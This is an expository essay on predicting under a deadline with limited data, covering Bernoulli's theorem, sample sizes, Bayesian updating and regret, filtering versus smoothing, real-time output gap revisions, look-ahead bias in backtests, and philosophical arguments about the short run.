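# Prediction by agents who cannot wait for enough data

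## The agent's problem and the statistics it borrows

Prediction under a deadline means stating how likely something is before there is enough evidence to settle it. Most of the methods for doing this come from statistics. But the best-known results in statistics describe what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, or what a person can infer from a complete record. Someone who has to act sooner has only a limited number of observations and an incomplete record.

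The example used throughout is an event that either happens or doesn't each day, such as a ferry running late. Its probability p is unknown but the same every day, and no day's outcome affects another's. An agent observes one outcome per day and must give an estimate of p by a fixed date, and money or safety depends on that estimate.

An agent is a decision-maker, such as a person, company, animal or program, that must predict and act from inside the events it predicts. An outside observer analyses a finished record, or many repeated histories, and loses nothing by waiting. A historian with ten years of a ferry's logbooks is an outside observer, and so is a mathematician who asks what would happen if the ferry sailed forever.

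The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers, also considered agents who must act without waiting for more data. In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713; English translation in Sung 1966, *Translations from James Bernoulli*), he defined the art of conjecture as measuring probabilities in order to choose better in decisions and actions. His fifth axiom is to put off acting in doubtful matters until more is known. But if "the occasion allows no delay of action", one should take the safer or more probable of two options, even if neither is safe or probable in itself. For example, a person who can escape a burning house only by jumping should jump from a lower storey rather than from the roof.

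### What counting days can deliver

The observations an agent has collected are its sample. An estimator is a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. The obvious estimator here is the sample proportion, X/n, where X is the number of late days and n is the number of days observed.

Everyone knows that more observations make for a better guess. Bernoulli remarked that even the stupidest man knows it by instinct. He worried about something less obvious, which was whether the improvement might have a ceiling, so that no number of observations would ever make one more than, say, three-quarters certain of being close to the truth. His theorem, the first version of the law of large numbers, rules the ceiling out. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, gives it in modern notation: choose any small tolerance ε and any large number c, and there is a sample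 size beyond which

P( |X/n − p| > ε ) < 1/(c + 1).

The chance that the sample proportion differs from p by more than ε can be made as small as we like by making n large enough.

Seneta distinguishes the limit theorem in this result, in which the proportion approaches p as n grows without bound, from a less-discussed method for calculating a sufficient sample size. Bernoulli worked out the sample size for an urn in which three pebbles in every five are white. For the odds to be 1,000 to 1 that the observed proportion of white falls between 29/50 and 31/50, his bound requires 25,550 draws, which would take seventy years at one draw a day. Each further tenfold increase in the odds requires another 5,708 draws, or nearly sixteen years. The bound is crude, and Arthur Dempster, in the preface to Sung's translation, thinks it plausible that Bernoulli put off publishing because he could not sharpen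 it. Modern approximations reduce the requirement to about 6,500 draws, which would still take eighteen years.

The sharper figure comes from the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Score a late day as 1 and a punctual day as 0. A single day's score then has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent days add up, so the count of late days has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the count by n divides its variance by n². The sample proportion therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root:

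standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n ).

The proportion also closely follows the bell-shaped normal curve once np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, according to a rule of thumb taught at Emory University. About 95% of the area under a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

Suppose the agent wants its estimate to be within 0.05 of p with 95% confidence. It sets 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/0.05)². This formula requires p, which the agent doesn't know yet, so MacEwan University's *Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion* uses the value of p that gives the largest n. That value is one half, where p(1 − p) = 0.25 and n = 384.16, which rounds up to 385. The agent must therefore watch the ferry for 385 days, or a year and twenty days.

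Prior knowledge of p can reduce the number of observations an agent needs, but not always by much. An agent that already knows p is between 0.6 and 0.8 needs 369 observations, which saves it sixteen days. If p is near 0.1, the same formula gives 139, but an error of 0.05 is then about half of p.

| Days observed | Standard error when p = 0.5 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
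| 30 | 0.091 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| 385 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1,537 (about 4 years) | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 9,604 (about 26 years) | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times the wait. An agent with a fixed date has to read the table from left to right, since the date sets n and the agent can only work out how wrong the estimate may be. Seneta finds the same difference between Jacob Bernoulli, who asked how many observations a given precision requires, and his nephew Nicolaus, who asked what precision a given number of observations allows. The agent faces Nicolaus's question. If the date is thirty days away and the ferry is late on fifteen of those days, the agent can estimate the chance of a late ferry as 0.5, give or take 0.18, which is too imprecise to show whether the ferry is usually late.

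### Working back from the record to p

Bernoulli's theorem starts with a known probability p and describes the records that p is likely to produce. The agent has a record and wants to infer p from it, which Seneta calls the inversion problem. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace saw that Bayes's theorem offers a way to solve this problem, but the agent must also specify what it believed about p before seeing the record.

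Those starting beliefs are the prior, the probabilities an agent holds before it sees new data. In Bayesian updating, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the ferry is late on 60% of days and that it is late on 30%, and gives each a probability of one half. On the first day the ferry is late. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of a late ferry under it, getting 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the first and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of two-thirds and one-third. The agent's probability that the ferry will be late tomorrow rises from 0.45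 to 0.50.

Laplace started by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, an agent that has seen k late days out of n should put the probability of a late ferry tomorrow at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Before any data, this estimate is one half. If the ferry is late on the first day, the estimate rises to two-thirds, while the sample proportion is 1. After ten days with seven late, the estimate is 0.67 and the sample proportion is 0.70. By day 385, the two differ by at most about 0.0026. The prior matters most when data are scarce, and for an agent that must predict soon, they may be scarce the whole time.

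How much these differences matter depends on the consequences of an error. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction or an action turned out to be. A common loss for probabilities is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, scored 1 if the ferry is late and 0 if it is on time. An agent that says 0.7 loses 0.09 if the ferry is late and 0.49 if it is on time. If the true p is 0.5, its average loss is 0.29. An agent that knew p and stated it would still lose 0.25 on average, because the ferry is unpredictable.

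The difference, 0.04, is the agent's regret for that day. Regret is how far an agent's total result falls short of a stated benchmark, here a forecaster who knows p. With squared loss, the average regret for one day is the squared distance between the stated number and p. If the agent states the sample proportion, its expected regret is p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error. For p = 0.5, that is 0.025 after ten days and 0.00065 after 385. Most of the reduction in regret that a year of waiting can bring therefore comes in the first few weeks. The result would be different for a loss that jumps when the estimate crosses some threshold.

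Regret can also build up over time. If the agent had to announce a number every day, starting after the first observation, its total regret with p = 0.5 would average about 1.6 over the first 385 announcements and about 2.2 over the first 3,850. The total grows by only about a third over ten times as many days, so the average per day shrinks towards zero. Learning theorists call this sublinear regret. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) call a class of problems learnable when some method guarantees sublinear regret on it.

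### Promises about the limit

An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, but not how soon it happens. The oldest example is the limit form of the law of large numbers. A more ambitious one is the main theorem of Leike and colleagues, which covers an agent that both predicts and acts. Their agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its posterior, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. They proved that the expected gap between this agent's prospects and the best possible prospects shrinks to zero over time. The rate is unknown, and they think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes of hypotheses as large as theirs.

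A guarantee about the limit that gives no rate of convergence allows any behaviour up to any given date. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam as saying that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer gives the example of an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and uses a standard method otherwise. At one observation a day, an agent would get 42 for 27 million years, yet in the limit the estimator is exactly as good as the standard method.

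Geyer still treats such theory as a heuristic, a source of methods that one then checks by simulation at the sample size one actually has. The figure of 385 rests on the normal curve, which is itself a limiting approximation, but it passes a similar check. An exact count for 385 days with p = 0.5 gives about 94.7%, where the approximation gives 95%.

Asymptotic guarantees usually rest on some mix of four assumptions. The oldest is that the process stays the same, as Bernoulli's urn holds the same pebbles at every draw. In *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected to Bernoulli that the world is not like that, because new diseases keep arriving and so no number of past deaths can determine what people will die of later. Bernoulli replied that one must then make new observations, which works for anyone with time to start again. An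 agent can't rely on this assumption when p changes (called drift) before the agent has collected enough days of data to estimate p accurately.

Another assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Bernoulli did not need it, because someone who only watches the ferry does no harm to the harbour by guessing badly. Leike and colleagues need it for their result on regret because their agent learns by trying things. The assumption fails when a wrong move can land the agent in a trap, a situation that it cannot leave and that rules out good results from then on.

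A third assumption is that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the ferry were late on 45% of days, the agent that allowed only 60% and 30% would have no true hypothesis to find. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this condition realizability in *Embedded Agency*. They point out that an agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it may be unable to hold even one complete and accurate model of that world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that when the world contains other agents who reason as this one does, the true world can fall outside the class of worlds the agent can consider.

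The last assumption is unlimited time, and theorists tend to keep it even when they give up the others. In *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) criticize much of learning theory for ignoring time and the effects of decisions, and say that machine learning has succeeded mostly in unchanging settings with many trials. They study an agent that has a single life in a changing world, with no resets. But their theorem, that the agent's policy approaches the best possible one under certain assumptions, is still asymptotic. Bernoulli likewise imagined observations continuing "throughout all eternity". An agent lacks unlimited time when its deadline comes before its sample is large enough, or when working out the answer takes so long that the answer is no longer useful. As the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational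 Agents* explains in its section *Computational Limits*, there is little point in spending ten minutes to find out what would have been best ten minutes ago.

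## Judging the present with and without later data

An agent that has to act today needs an estimate of how things stand today, and some of the best evidence about today arrives tomorrow. Call the quantity the agent cares about the state. Write xₜ for the state on day t and yₜ for that day's observation, which equals xₜ plus some error. Statisticians distinguish three tasks by the observations that go into the estimate:

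- Forecasting estimates tomorrow's state, xₜ₊₁, from the observations up to today, y₁ to yₜ.
- Filtering estimates today's state, xₜ, from the same observations.
- Smoothing estimates xₜ from observations on both sides of it, y₁ to y_T, where T is some later day.

An agent on day t can forecast and filter. It can also smooth its estimates of last month, but not its estimate for day t, when it has to act, because smoothing requires later data. An outside observer with a finished record can smooth the estimate for every day except the last.

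If the state never changes, as with the ferry's fixed chance p of running late, later observations are no more informative than earlier ones. An agent that started counting a month sooner could estimate p as well as one that waited a month longer. If the state does change, later observations give information that earlier ones can't.

### A delay that wanders

Suppose the ferry has an underlying delay, in minutes, that depends on its engine and on harbour traffic. This delay follows a random walk, which means that each day it changes by a random step with mean zero and variance 1, independent of all earlier steps. Passengers measure the underlying delay plus the effect of that day's chance events, which also has mean zero and variance 1. Orphanides and van Norden (1999), in *The Reliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, list this "local level" model among the simplest that economists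 use to separate a trend from noise. Assume the agent knows both variances and has only the current underlying delay left to learn.

Let F be the error variance of the agent's estimate of today's underlying delay, after it has seen today's observation. Because the next step has mean zero, the best forecast for tomorrow is the same number. Tomorrow's step adds 1 to the variance, so the forecast has error variance

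P = F + 1.

The next day the agent holds two estimates of the same quantity, the forecast with error variance P and the new observation with error variance 1. The two errors are independent. The best combination weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, and the precisions add up:

1/F = 1/P + 1, or F = P/(P + 1).

After a few days the variances settle into a steady state, in which F is the same every day. Putting F = P − 1 into the last equation gives P² − P − 1 = 0. The positive solution is the golden ratio, P = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62, so F is about 0.62.

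An observer who also has data from later days can run the calculation backwards from the end of the record. A random walk has the same statistics in both directions, so this gives a second estimate of xₜ from the days after t, with error variance 1.618. Its error is independent of the error in the filtered estimate, so the precisions add again, giving 1/0.618 + 1/1.618 = 2.236, or √5. The smoothed estimate has error variance 1/√5, or about 0.45.

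| Task | Error variance | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's state | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Filtering today's state | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Smoothing a past state | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A longer record of past observations barely narrows the gap between 0.62 and 0.45. If an agent starts with no idea of the delay, its error variance is 1 after one observation, 0.667 after two, 0.625 after three and 0.619 after four. More past data can't bring the variance below 0.618, so ten more years of logbooks would reduce it by less than 0.001. Old observations matter little because the delay has drifted since. Today's observation gets 62% of the weight in the estimate, yesterday's gets 24%, and one from ten days ago gets about 0.004%.

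Later observations reduce the error much faster. One extra day of data cuts the error variance for day t from 0.618 to 0.472, which is 85% of the reduction possible from all later data, and a second day brings that to 98%. The agent lacks the next one or two days' observations, which it can get only by waiting.

Later data also changes past estimates when nobody has corrected a figure or changed the model. Say the agent expected an underlying delay of 10 minutes and then measured 14, so its estimate became 12.5. If the next day's delay is 9 minutes, the best estimate for the earlier day drops to 11.7. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), a study of trend inflation, describes the same behaviour in models whose trend has random shocks of its own.

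Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, show that the variance of the revision equals the filtered error variance minus the smoothed one. Here the revision variance is 0.17, just over a quarter of the agent's total error variance of 0.62. The rest remains even after all the data are in, so revisions never reveal it. Large revisions therefore prove that the original estimates were poor, but poor estimates may also be revised only slightly.

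### The output gap as it looked at the time

The output gap is the difference between an economy's output and its normal capacity, usually given as a percentage. Central banks watch it because output above capacity tends to push prices up, while output below capacity leaves people and machines idle. Economists can't observe capacity directly, so they infer it by drawing a trend through past output. The value they most need is the latest one, at the end of the trend line.

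Orphanides and van Norden measured how much this matters for the United States. They used the output figures the government had published by each quarter, before later corrections. For every quarter from 1966 to 1997, they computed the gap an economist could have computed at the time, then compared it with the gap for the same quarter based on the figures available in early 2000.

They did this with eight methods. Three fit a fixed trend to the logarithm of output, using a straight line, a line with a bend at the end of 1973, or a quadratic curve. The Hodrick–Prescott filter fits a flexible trend but penalizes changes in its slope. The Watson and Harvey–Clark models treat the trend as a random walk, much like the ferry's delay, with extra features. The Kuttner and Gerlach–Smets models add inflation data to those two.

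The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. The noise-to-signal ratio, which is the root-mean-square revision divided by the standard deviation of the final gap, exceeded 1 for six of the eight methods and was still 0.69 for the best of them, the bent line. For five methods, the original and final estimates disagreed in more than 40% of quarters about whether the economy was above or below capacity. The errors also persisted from quarter to quarter, so an official couldn't count on this quarter's error to cancel last quarter's.

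During the 1975 recession, official estimates put output more than 10% below potential, and the straight-line method gave a similar figure from the data then available. With later data, the same method put output for that period roughly at potential.

The two likely causes of revisions this large are corrected figures and hindsight, and the study separates them. It first recomputes each gap from the corrected figures but still stops the record at the quarter in question, so any change from the original estimate must come from the corrections. For the models with estimated parameters, it then uses parameters fitted to the whole record but still filters, and finally it smooths. The table gives the root-mean-square size of each change in percentage points. These sizes don't add up to the size of the total revision because the changes partly cancel or reinforce one another.

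| Method | Whole revision | Corrected figures | Re-estimated parameters | Later observations, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott | 1.83 | 0.66 | none | 1.60 |
| Harvey–Clark | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 |
| Gerlach–Smets | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.02 |

With the Hodrick–Prescott filter and the Harvey–Clark model, the parameters barely change, and most of the revision comes from using later data to judge earlier periods. The Watson and Kuttner models assume that trend growth is constant, but American growth slowed over the period, so each new stretch of data lowered the estimated growth rate and with it the estimate of past capacity. In the Gerlach–Smets model, corrected figures mattered about as much as re-estimation. Overall, though, most of the revisions would have remained even if the first-release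 statistics had been perfect.

The errors were worst around the peaks before recessions, when a good estimate would have been most useful. All eight methods underestimated the gap there on average, seven of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. An economist at a peak hasn't yet seen the fall that follows, and can easily mistake part of the boom for growth in capacity.

### Have the estimates improved?

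The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, weigh the results of several of these methods and add their own judgement. Edge and Rudd (2012), in *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, found that this had come to work rather well. For 1996 to 2006, the root-mean-square revision was 0.71 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the final gap was 1.50. Orphanides had earlier found corresponding figures of 2.8 and 2.4 for the staff's estimates for 1980 to 1992. To test whether a calmer economy explained the change, Edge and Rudd ran six purely statistical methods over both periods. Five of them did no better in the later period relative to the size of the gap, which suggests that something in the staff's own procedure explains the improvement.

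Their "final" estimates dated from December 2006. In the version they published in 2016, the final estimates for 1994 to 2006 dated from October 2008, and the noise-to-signal ratio was 0.53. Quast and Wolters (2023), in *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, repeated the test with the staff's December 2016 estimates as the final ones. The ratio rose to 0.92, and the improvement on the 1980s was no longer statistically significant. Most of the difference came from one revision in March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimates of capacity after the financial crisis, which raised the gap for years going back to 2001.

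The dispute is over which later estimate to use in place of the true value, which nobody ever observes. The latest estimate uses the most data and reflects lessons from the crisis. But Quast and Wolters concede that staff may sometimes revise the distant past merely to keep a new trend consistent, without measuring the past any better. As a compromise, they judge each estimate against the first substantially revised estimate after the next recession, and they get much the same result as with the 2016 figures.

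They also found that for most statistical methods the choice of final date hardly matters, because nearly all the revision is over within two years. This fits the ferry example, where the model is fixed and the data needed for hindsight arrive quickly. The Federal Reserve's large revisions came later because economists had changed their minds about the model, which can happen at any time. The firmest finding, though a narrower one, is that the staff no longer consistently judge the economy to be weaker than it later appears, as they did in the 1980s. This holds whichever final estimate one uses. For 2007 to 2014 Quast and Wolters report a ratio of 0.57, but the final estimates for that test came only two years after the period ended, so the result is open to their own objection.

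Better measurement of the present is a more direct remedy. In the ferry example, a second independent reading each day, as noisy as the first, would cut the filtered error variance from 0.62 to 0.37 and the advantage of hindsight from 0.17 to 0.08. Unemployment data seem to help in a similar way with estimates of the output gap. In *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020) added unemployment to a model of output alone and found that a version of the noise-to-signal ratio fell from 0.7 to 0.5, mainly because later observations changed the estimates less. Adding only inflation helped little. They warn against pursuing stability for its own sake, since a model in which the gap never changes would be perfectly stable but useless. They also found that the Federal Reserve's estimates were much less reliable in the three years before recessions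 began, with a ratio of 2.47.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *The usefulness of output gaps for policy analysis*, an OECD paper, is fairly favourable to first estimates of the current year but finds forecasts a year ahead poor. One would expect that order from 0.62 and 1.62. *Real time estimates of the euro area output gap*, by Marcellino and Musso, found that even the sign of the gap was very uncertain in estimates from 1999 to 2006. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) reports much better results, with estimates from 2017 onward that converge to the final ones. But its test is "quasi-real-time", which normally means using corrected figures, and it shows what economists would have seen if they had already been using the 2025 procedure.

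### Tests that let the future in

A test on past data has look-ahead error when the forecasting rule uses information that didn't exist on the date of the forecast. It's easy to introduce this error by accident with smoothed estimates, because they are listed in a spreadsheet under the date they describe, with nothing to show when they could have been computed.

The ferry example shows how much later data can make a rule look better than it is. Suppose a tester uses each day's smoothed delay as the forecast for the next day. Later days carry a weight of 0.618/2.236, or about 0.28, in the smoothed estimate. Each of their delays includes the whole step from the current day to the next, so the "forecast" already contains 28% of that step. Its error variance is 1 + 0.45 − 2 × 0.28, or about 0.89, but no agent without later data can get below 1.62. The test makes the rule's error variance look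 45% lower than the best possible, and the tester may not notice anything odd.

Economists had long thought that the output gap helps to predict inflation. Orphanides and van Norden, in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that many estimates of the gap computed after the fact seem quite useful for this, but the estimates available at the time perform much less well. Kumar (2026), in *The Output Gap*, compared eight methods on American data since 1980 and found that using later data can also change how the methods rank. For forecasts of output growth, the Hodrick–Prescott filter reduces errors with revised data, but models with an unobserved trend do best in real time.

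Edge and Rudd found no such loss for the Federal Reserve's estimates of the output gap from the late 1990s to 2006. Forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead had a typical error of 0.48 percentage points with the real-time gap and 0.47 with the final one. A simple forecast from past inflation had an error of 0.53, but Edge and Rudd attach no significance to the difference. Their models also used the actual path of import prices over the forecast period, which no forecaster would have had.

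A clean test goes through the past one date at a time. At each date the tester takes the figures as published by then, fits the rule's parameters to those figures alone, and records the forecast before looking at the outcome. *Deep-$\pi^*$* does this for the surge of inflation after the pandemic, re-estimating every month. The tester must also use only the earlier data to tune any settings, such as how many recent observations to use.

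It is harder to keep hindsight out of the choice of method, because the tester already knows what happened later. Orphanides and van Norden faced this problem with the line that bends at the end of 1973. An economist in 1974 had no good reason to draw a bend there, so the two allowed the bend only from 1977, when the slowdown in growth was already being debated publicly. They also tried statistical tests for when an economist could have detected the change, and reached similar conclusions. Even so, the bent line did best of their eight methods, and its design relied more than any other's on knowing about the slowdown.

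### Judging decisions and explaining events

The same rule applies to judging a past decision. An official in 1975 who called for stimulus because output seemed 10% below capacity may have been wrong about the economy, but whether the decision was bad depends on the figures and methods available that year. Later data can show that an estimate was wrong, but even the best possible estimation method is sometimes wrong. If the ferry's steps and noise follow the normal curve, the best filtered estimate is off by more than a minute on about one day in five.

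A critic can still fairly ask whether the official allowed for the uncertainty, because an agent that can't know its error in advance can often estimate how large it is likely to be. But that estimate can be wrong as well. Orphanides and van Norden found that the Harvey–Clark model predicted the size of its own revisions well, at 1.75 percentage points against an actual 1.82, while the Kuttner model predicted 1.32 against an actual 3.98. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* reports that in the euro area, too, both the output gap estimates and the measures of their uncertainty could be unreliable.

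The observer's view is the right one for explaining what happened to the economy. A historian who wants to know whether output was below capacity in 1975 should use all the later data. But a historian explaining why officials acted as they did should use the figures they had at the time. Barbarino and colleagues put various estimates of the gap between output and capacity into a standard formula for setting interest rates. In the later part of the period they studied, the Federal Reserve's real-time estimates gave rates closer to the ones it actually set than its revised estimates did, though the fit was poor in the earlier part.

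An agent can also smooth its past observations to learn how much the ferry's delay tends to change in a day and how noisy the measurements are, which helps it filter better. Once it knows those two variances, studying the past further doesn't improve its estimate for today, because that estimate already uses all the information in the earlier observations.

Even later data do not always show whether the economy was above or below capacity. In the Harvey–Clark and Gerlach–Smets models, the 95% margins around the final, smoothed gap, estimated with data up to 2000, include zero in virtually every quarter from 1966 to 1997.

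## Whether success in the long run justifies a single prediction

An agent that can't wait for more data can still choose a method that does well over many cases. Philosophers have long asked whether this gives the agent a reason to trust the method in the one case it faces. The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, in the posthumous collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), posed the question with two packs of cards. One pack holds twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other holds twenty-five black and one red. A man must choose a pack and draw one card, and he will never draw again. A red card sends him to eternal happiness and a black one to eternal misery.

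A man who needs a red card and can draw only once should obviously choose the pack that is mostly red. Peirce found it hard to say why, because he took probability to be the proportion of inferences of a certain kind that turn out true. On this account, a probability of 25/26 for red means that in many draws from such a pack, about 96% of the cards are red. But this man's single card will be either red or black. If it is black, he can say that he acted in accordance with reason, but Peirce thinks this only shows that his reason was worthless. If it is red, Peirce considers that a happy accident. The man can't even say that he might have drawn black from the other pack, because Peirce holds that an "if" statement is true only when it describes what happens every time the condition holds, and here there is only one occasion.

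Peirce thought that making many choices in a lifetime doesn't solve the problem, because the number is still finite and the total can still go against the odds. A lifetime of choices therefore differs from a single draw only in degree. Living forever wouldn't help either. Peirce describes a gambler who bets a dollar and doubles his stake after every loss, so that his first win leaves him a dollar ahead. If he starts with $1,023 and bets on a fair coin, ten straight losses will ruin him. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024 each time he begins again at one dollar, so he will probably win for a while and then lose everything. Peirce went too far in believing that every insurance company must eventually fail for similar reasons, since a company that takes in more than it pays out on average, and keeps the surplus, may survive forever.

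Peirce's own solution was that a reasoner must care about the whole community of reasoners, with no limit in time, as well as its own fate. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever face the two packs has a good reason to choose the red one. If a million people choose it, about 962,000 of them will be happy, compared with about 38,000 if they choose the other. Peirce didn't demand actual heroism, because he thought a selfish man could recognize what such a person would do and copy it.

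It isn't clear why a selfish man should copy someone whose aims he doesn't share. The community's history also happens only once, and if the community is finite, its overall results can go against the odds just as one person's can. Peirce saw no reason to think that the human race would last forever, and asked only that we hope it might. In *The Short Run*, Salmon (1955) credited Peirce as the first to appreciate the difficulty and called it the problem of the short run. He wrote that without a solution, we can't say why knowing probabilities is useful or why they should affect practical decisions.

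Many Bayesians avoid Peirce's starting point by treating probability as a degree of confidence, which can apply to a single event. The man is 25/26 confident of drawing red from one pack and 1/26 confident of drawing it from the other, so he picks the first. But he still needs a reason to match his confidence to the proportion of red cards. He can adopt a rule that ties confidence to known chances, but that is a further assumption. The cards are also an easy case because he knows what each pack contains, whereas someone waiting for a ferry has to learn the chance of a late one from past arrivals.

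### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Induction is inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify it. As Salmon explains in *The Problem of Induction*, the conclusion goes beyond the premises, so logic can't guarantee it. Induction's past success doesn't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is itself induction. Salmon compares defending induction this way to looking into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works.

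The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion but argued that induction was still worth using. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Nature is either uniform or not uniform.
2. If nature is uniform, induction will succeed.
3. If nature is not uniform, no method will succeed.

It follows that if any method succeeds, induction will. An agent that wants to predict therefore has nothing to lose by using it.

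Reichenbach defined a probability as the limit of a proportion in an infinite sequence, so the probability of a late day is the limit of Fₙ, the proportion of late days among the first n days. In this argument, a method succeeds if it finds that limit to within some small distance δ. His rule of induction is to observe Fₙ and posit that the proportion will settle within δ of it. If the limit exists, there is some day N after which Fₙ always stays within δ of it, so the rule gives a correct answer every day from then on. If there is no limit, no method can find one. And if the crystal gazer really did keep predicting correctly, induction could find and project the gazer's rate of success, since that is also a frequency.

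Salmon objected that uniformity comes in degrees, so the choice between a uniform and a non-uniform nature is a false one. Shaffer restates the argument with a scale of uniformity from 0 to 1 and finds that Reichenbach's conclusion still holds. Laurence BonJour's objection is harder to answer. He objects that the argument gives no reason to think any inductive conclusion is even likely to be true, which Reichenbach admitted. For an agent with a deadline, the difficulty is that the argument shows that N exists but gives no idea of how large it is.

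A rule that predicts 0.9 for the first billion days and the observed proportion from then on finds the limit whenever Reichenbach's rule does, because the two rules make identical predictions after the first billion days. His argument therefore supports both equally. But the billion-day rule, like Geyer's estimator that returns 42, is useless to an agent with a deadline. If the ferry is late half the time, the rule's regret under squared loss is 0.16 a day, against an expected 0.025 for the sample proportion after ten days. The choice of 0.9 was also arbitrary. For any prediction someone might want to make tomorrow, there is a rule that makes it and still finds the limit.

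According to Hacking's *Discussion: Salmon's Vindication*, Reichenbach thought a rule for estimating frequencies sensible only if its estimates converge to the actual long-run frequency. That requirement is reasonable, since it excludes a rule that gives 0.9 whatever the data, but it leaves infinitely many rules to choose from. Salmon claimed to have saved Reichenbach's argument, and Hacking's paper describes difficulties with that claim.

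One way to choose among the rules is by speed. Nielsen and Eric Wofsey studied speed-optimal rules, meaning roughly that no rival finds the limit sooner on some sequences without being slower on others (Nielsen 2019, *Essays on Learning and Induction*). They proved that predictions from such a rule must be dynamically coherent, or consistent with one another over time. So a standard for the long run can constrain predictions in the short run. But a coherent agent can still be badly wrong for years, for example if it begins mistakenly almost certain that the ferry is always late.

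The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that a limiting frequency is compatible with any finite beginning. A sequence that starts with ten late days in a row can have a limiting frequency of 0.1 or 0.9, or no limit at all. After n days, those first ten contribute at most 10/n to the proportion of late days, and this approaches zero as n grows. An agent therefore can't use ten observations to rule out any limit, and knowing the limit wouldn't let it rule out any particular run of ten days.

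Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, accepts Hájek's arguments against treating the infinite sequence as a separate, idealized model of the real process, but sees no objection to using the limit as an inexact description of that process. Such a description suits a ferry that will sail for many years, but an agent with ten days of data still has to find out how inexact it is for those ten days.

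Even the correct limiting frequency can be the wrong probability for the next case. If the ferry is late every other day, the limiting frequency of late sailings is one half, and an agent that follows Reichenbach's rule will keep putting the probability of a late sailing close to 0.5. A passenger who has noticed the pattern can predict correctly whether each sailing will be late.

### What Bayesian agents expect of themselves

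Bayesian convergence theorems seem to offer more, because they concern an agent's whole set of beliefs. An agent might consider a hypothesis H about the complete infinite record, such as "in the long run the ferry is late on more than half of days", starting from a prior and updating it each day. The standard theorem is that the agent must assign probability 1 to its posterior for H approaching 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false.

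The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that when no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, explains that this rule lets one approximate H by an event that depends on only finitely many days. For any small ε, there is an event C, settled by the first m days, such that the probability that exactly one of C and H happens is less than ε. After m days the agent knows whether C happened, so its posterior for H is, on average, within 2ε of the correct value, 1 or 0. The agent can expect to get as close as it likes by choosing a smaller ε and waiting longer.

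That average uses the agent's own prior. Clark Glymour and John Earman objected, as Nielsen recounts, that the theorem describes only what Bayesian agents believe will happen to their opinions. An agent that is certain from the start that p is one third is also certain of converging to the truth, because it believes it already knows the truth. Nielsen showed that an agent's probabilities are sure to settle, with no exceptions, only if the prior probabilities of what it learns don't become arbitrarily small. An agent keeping a daily record usually can't meet that condition. With Laplace's prior, any particular ten-day record with seven late days has a prior probability of 1 in 1,320, and longer records are even less probable.

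A better theorem applies to the ferry. The statistician David Freedman proved it in 1963, and *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes it. It covers independent trials with fixed chances and finitely many possible outcomes. If the agent's prior gives some probability to every interval around the true p, its posterior will concentrate on p with probability 1. That probability is the true chance of convergence, whatever p is, rather than the agent's own confidence that it will converge. With infinitely many possible outcomes, though, an agent can give some probability to every region of the possibilities and still become confident of a false hypothesis.

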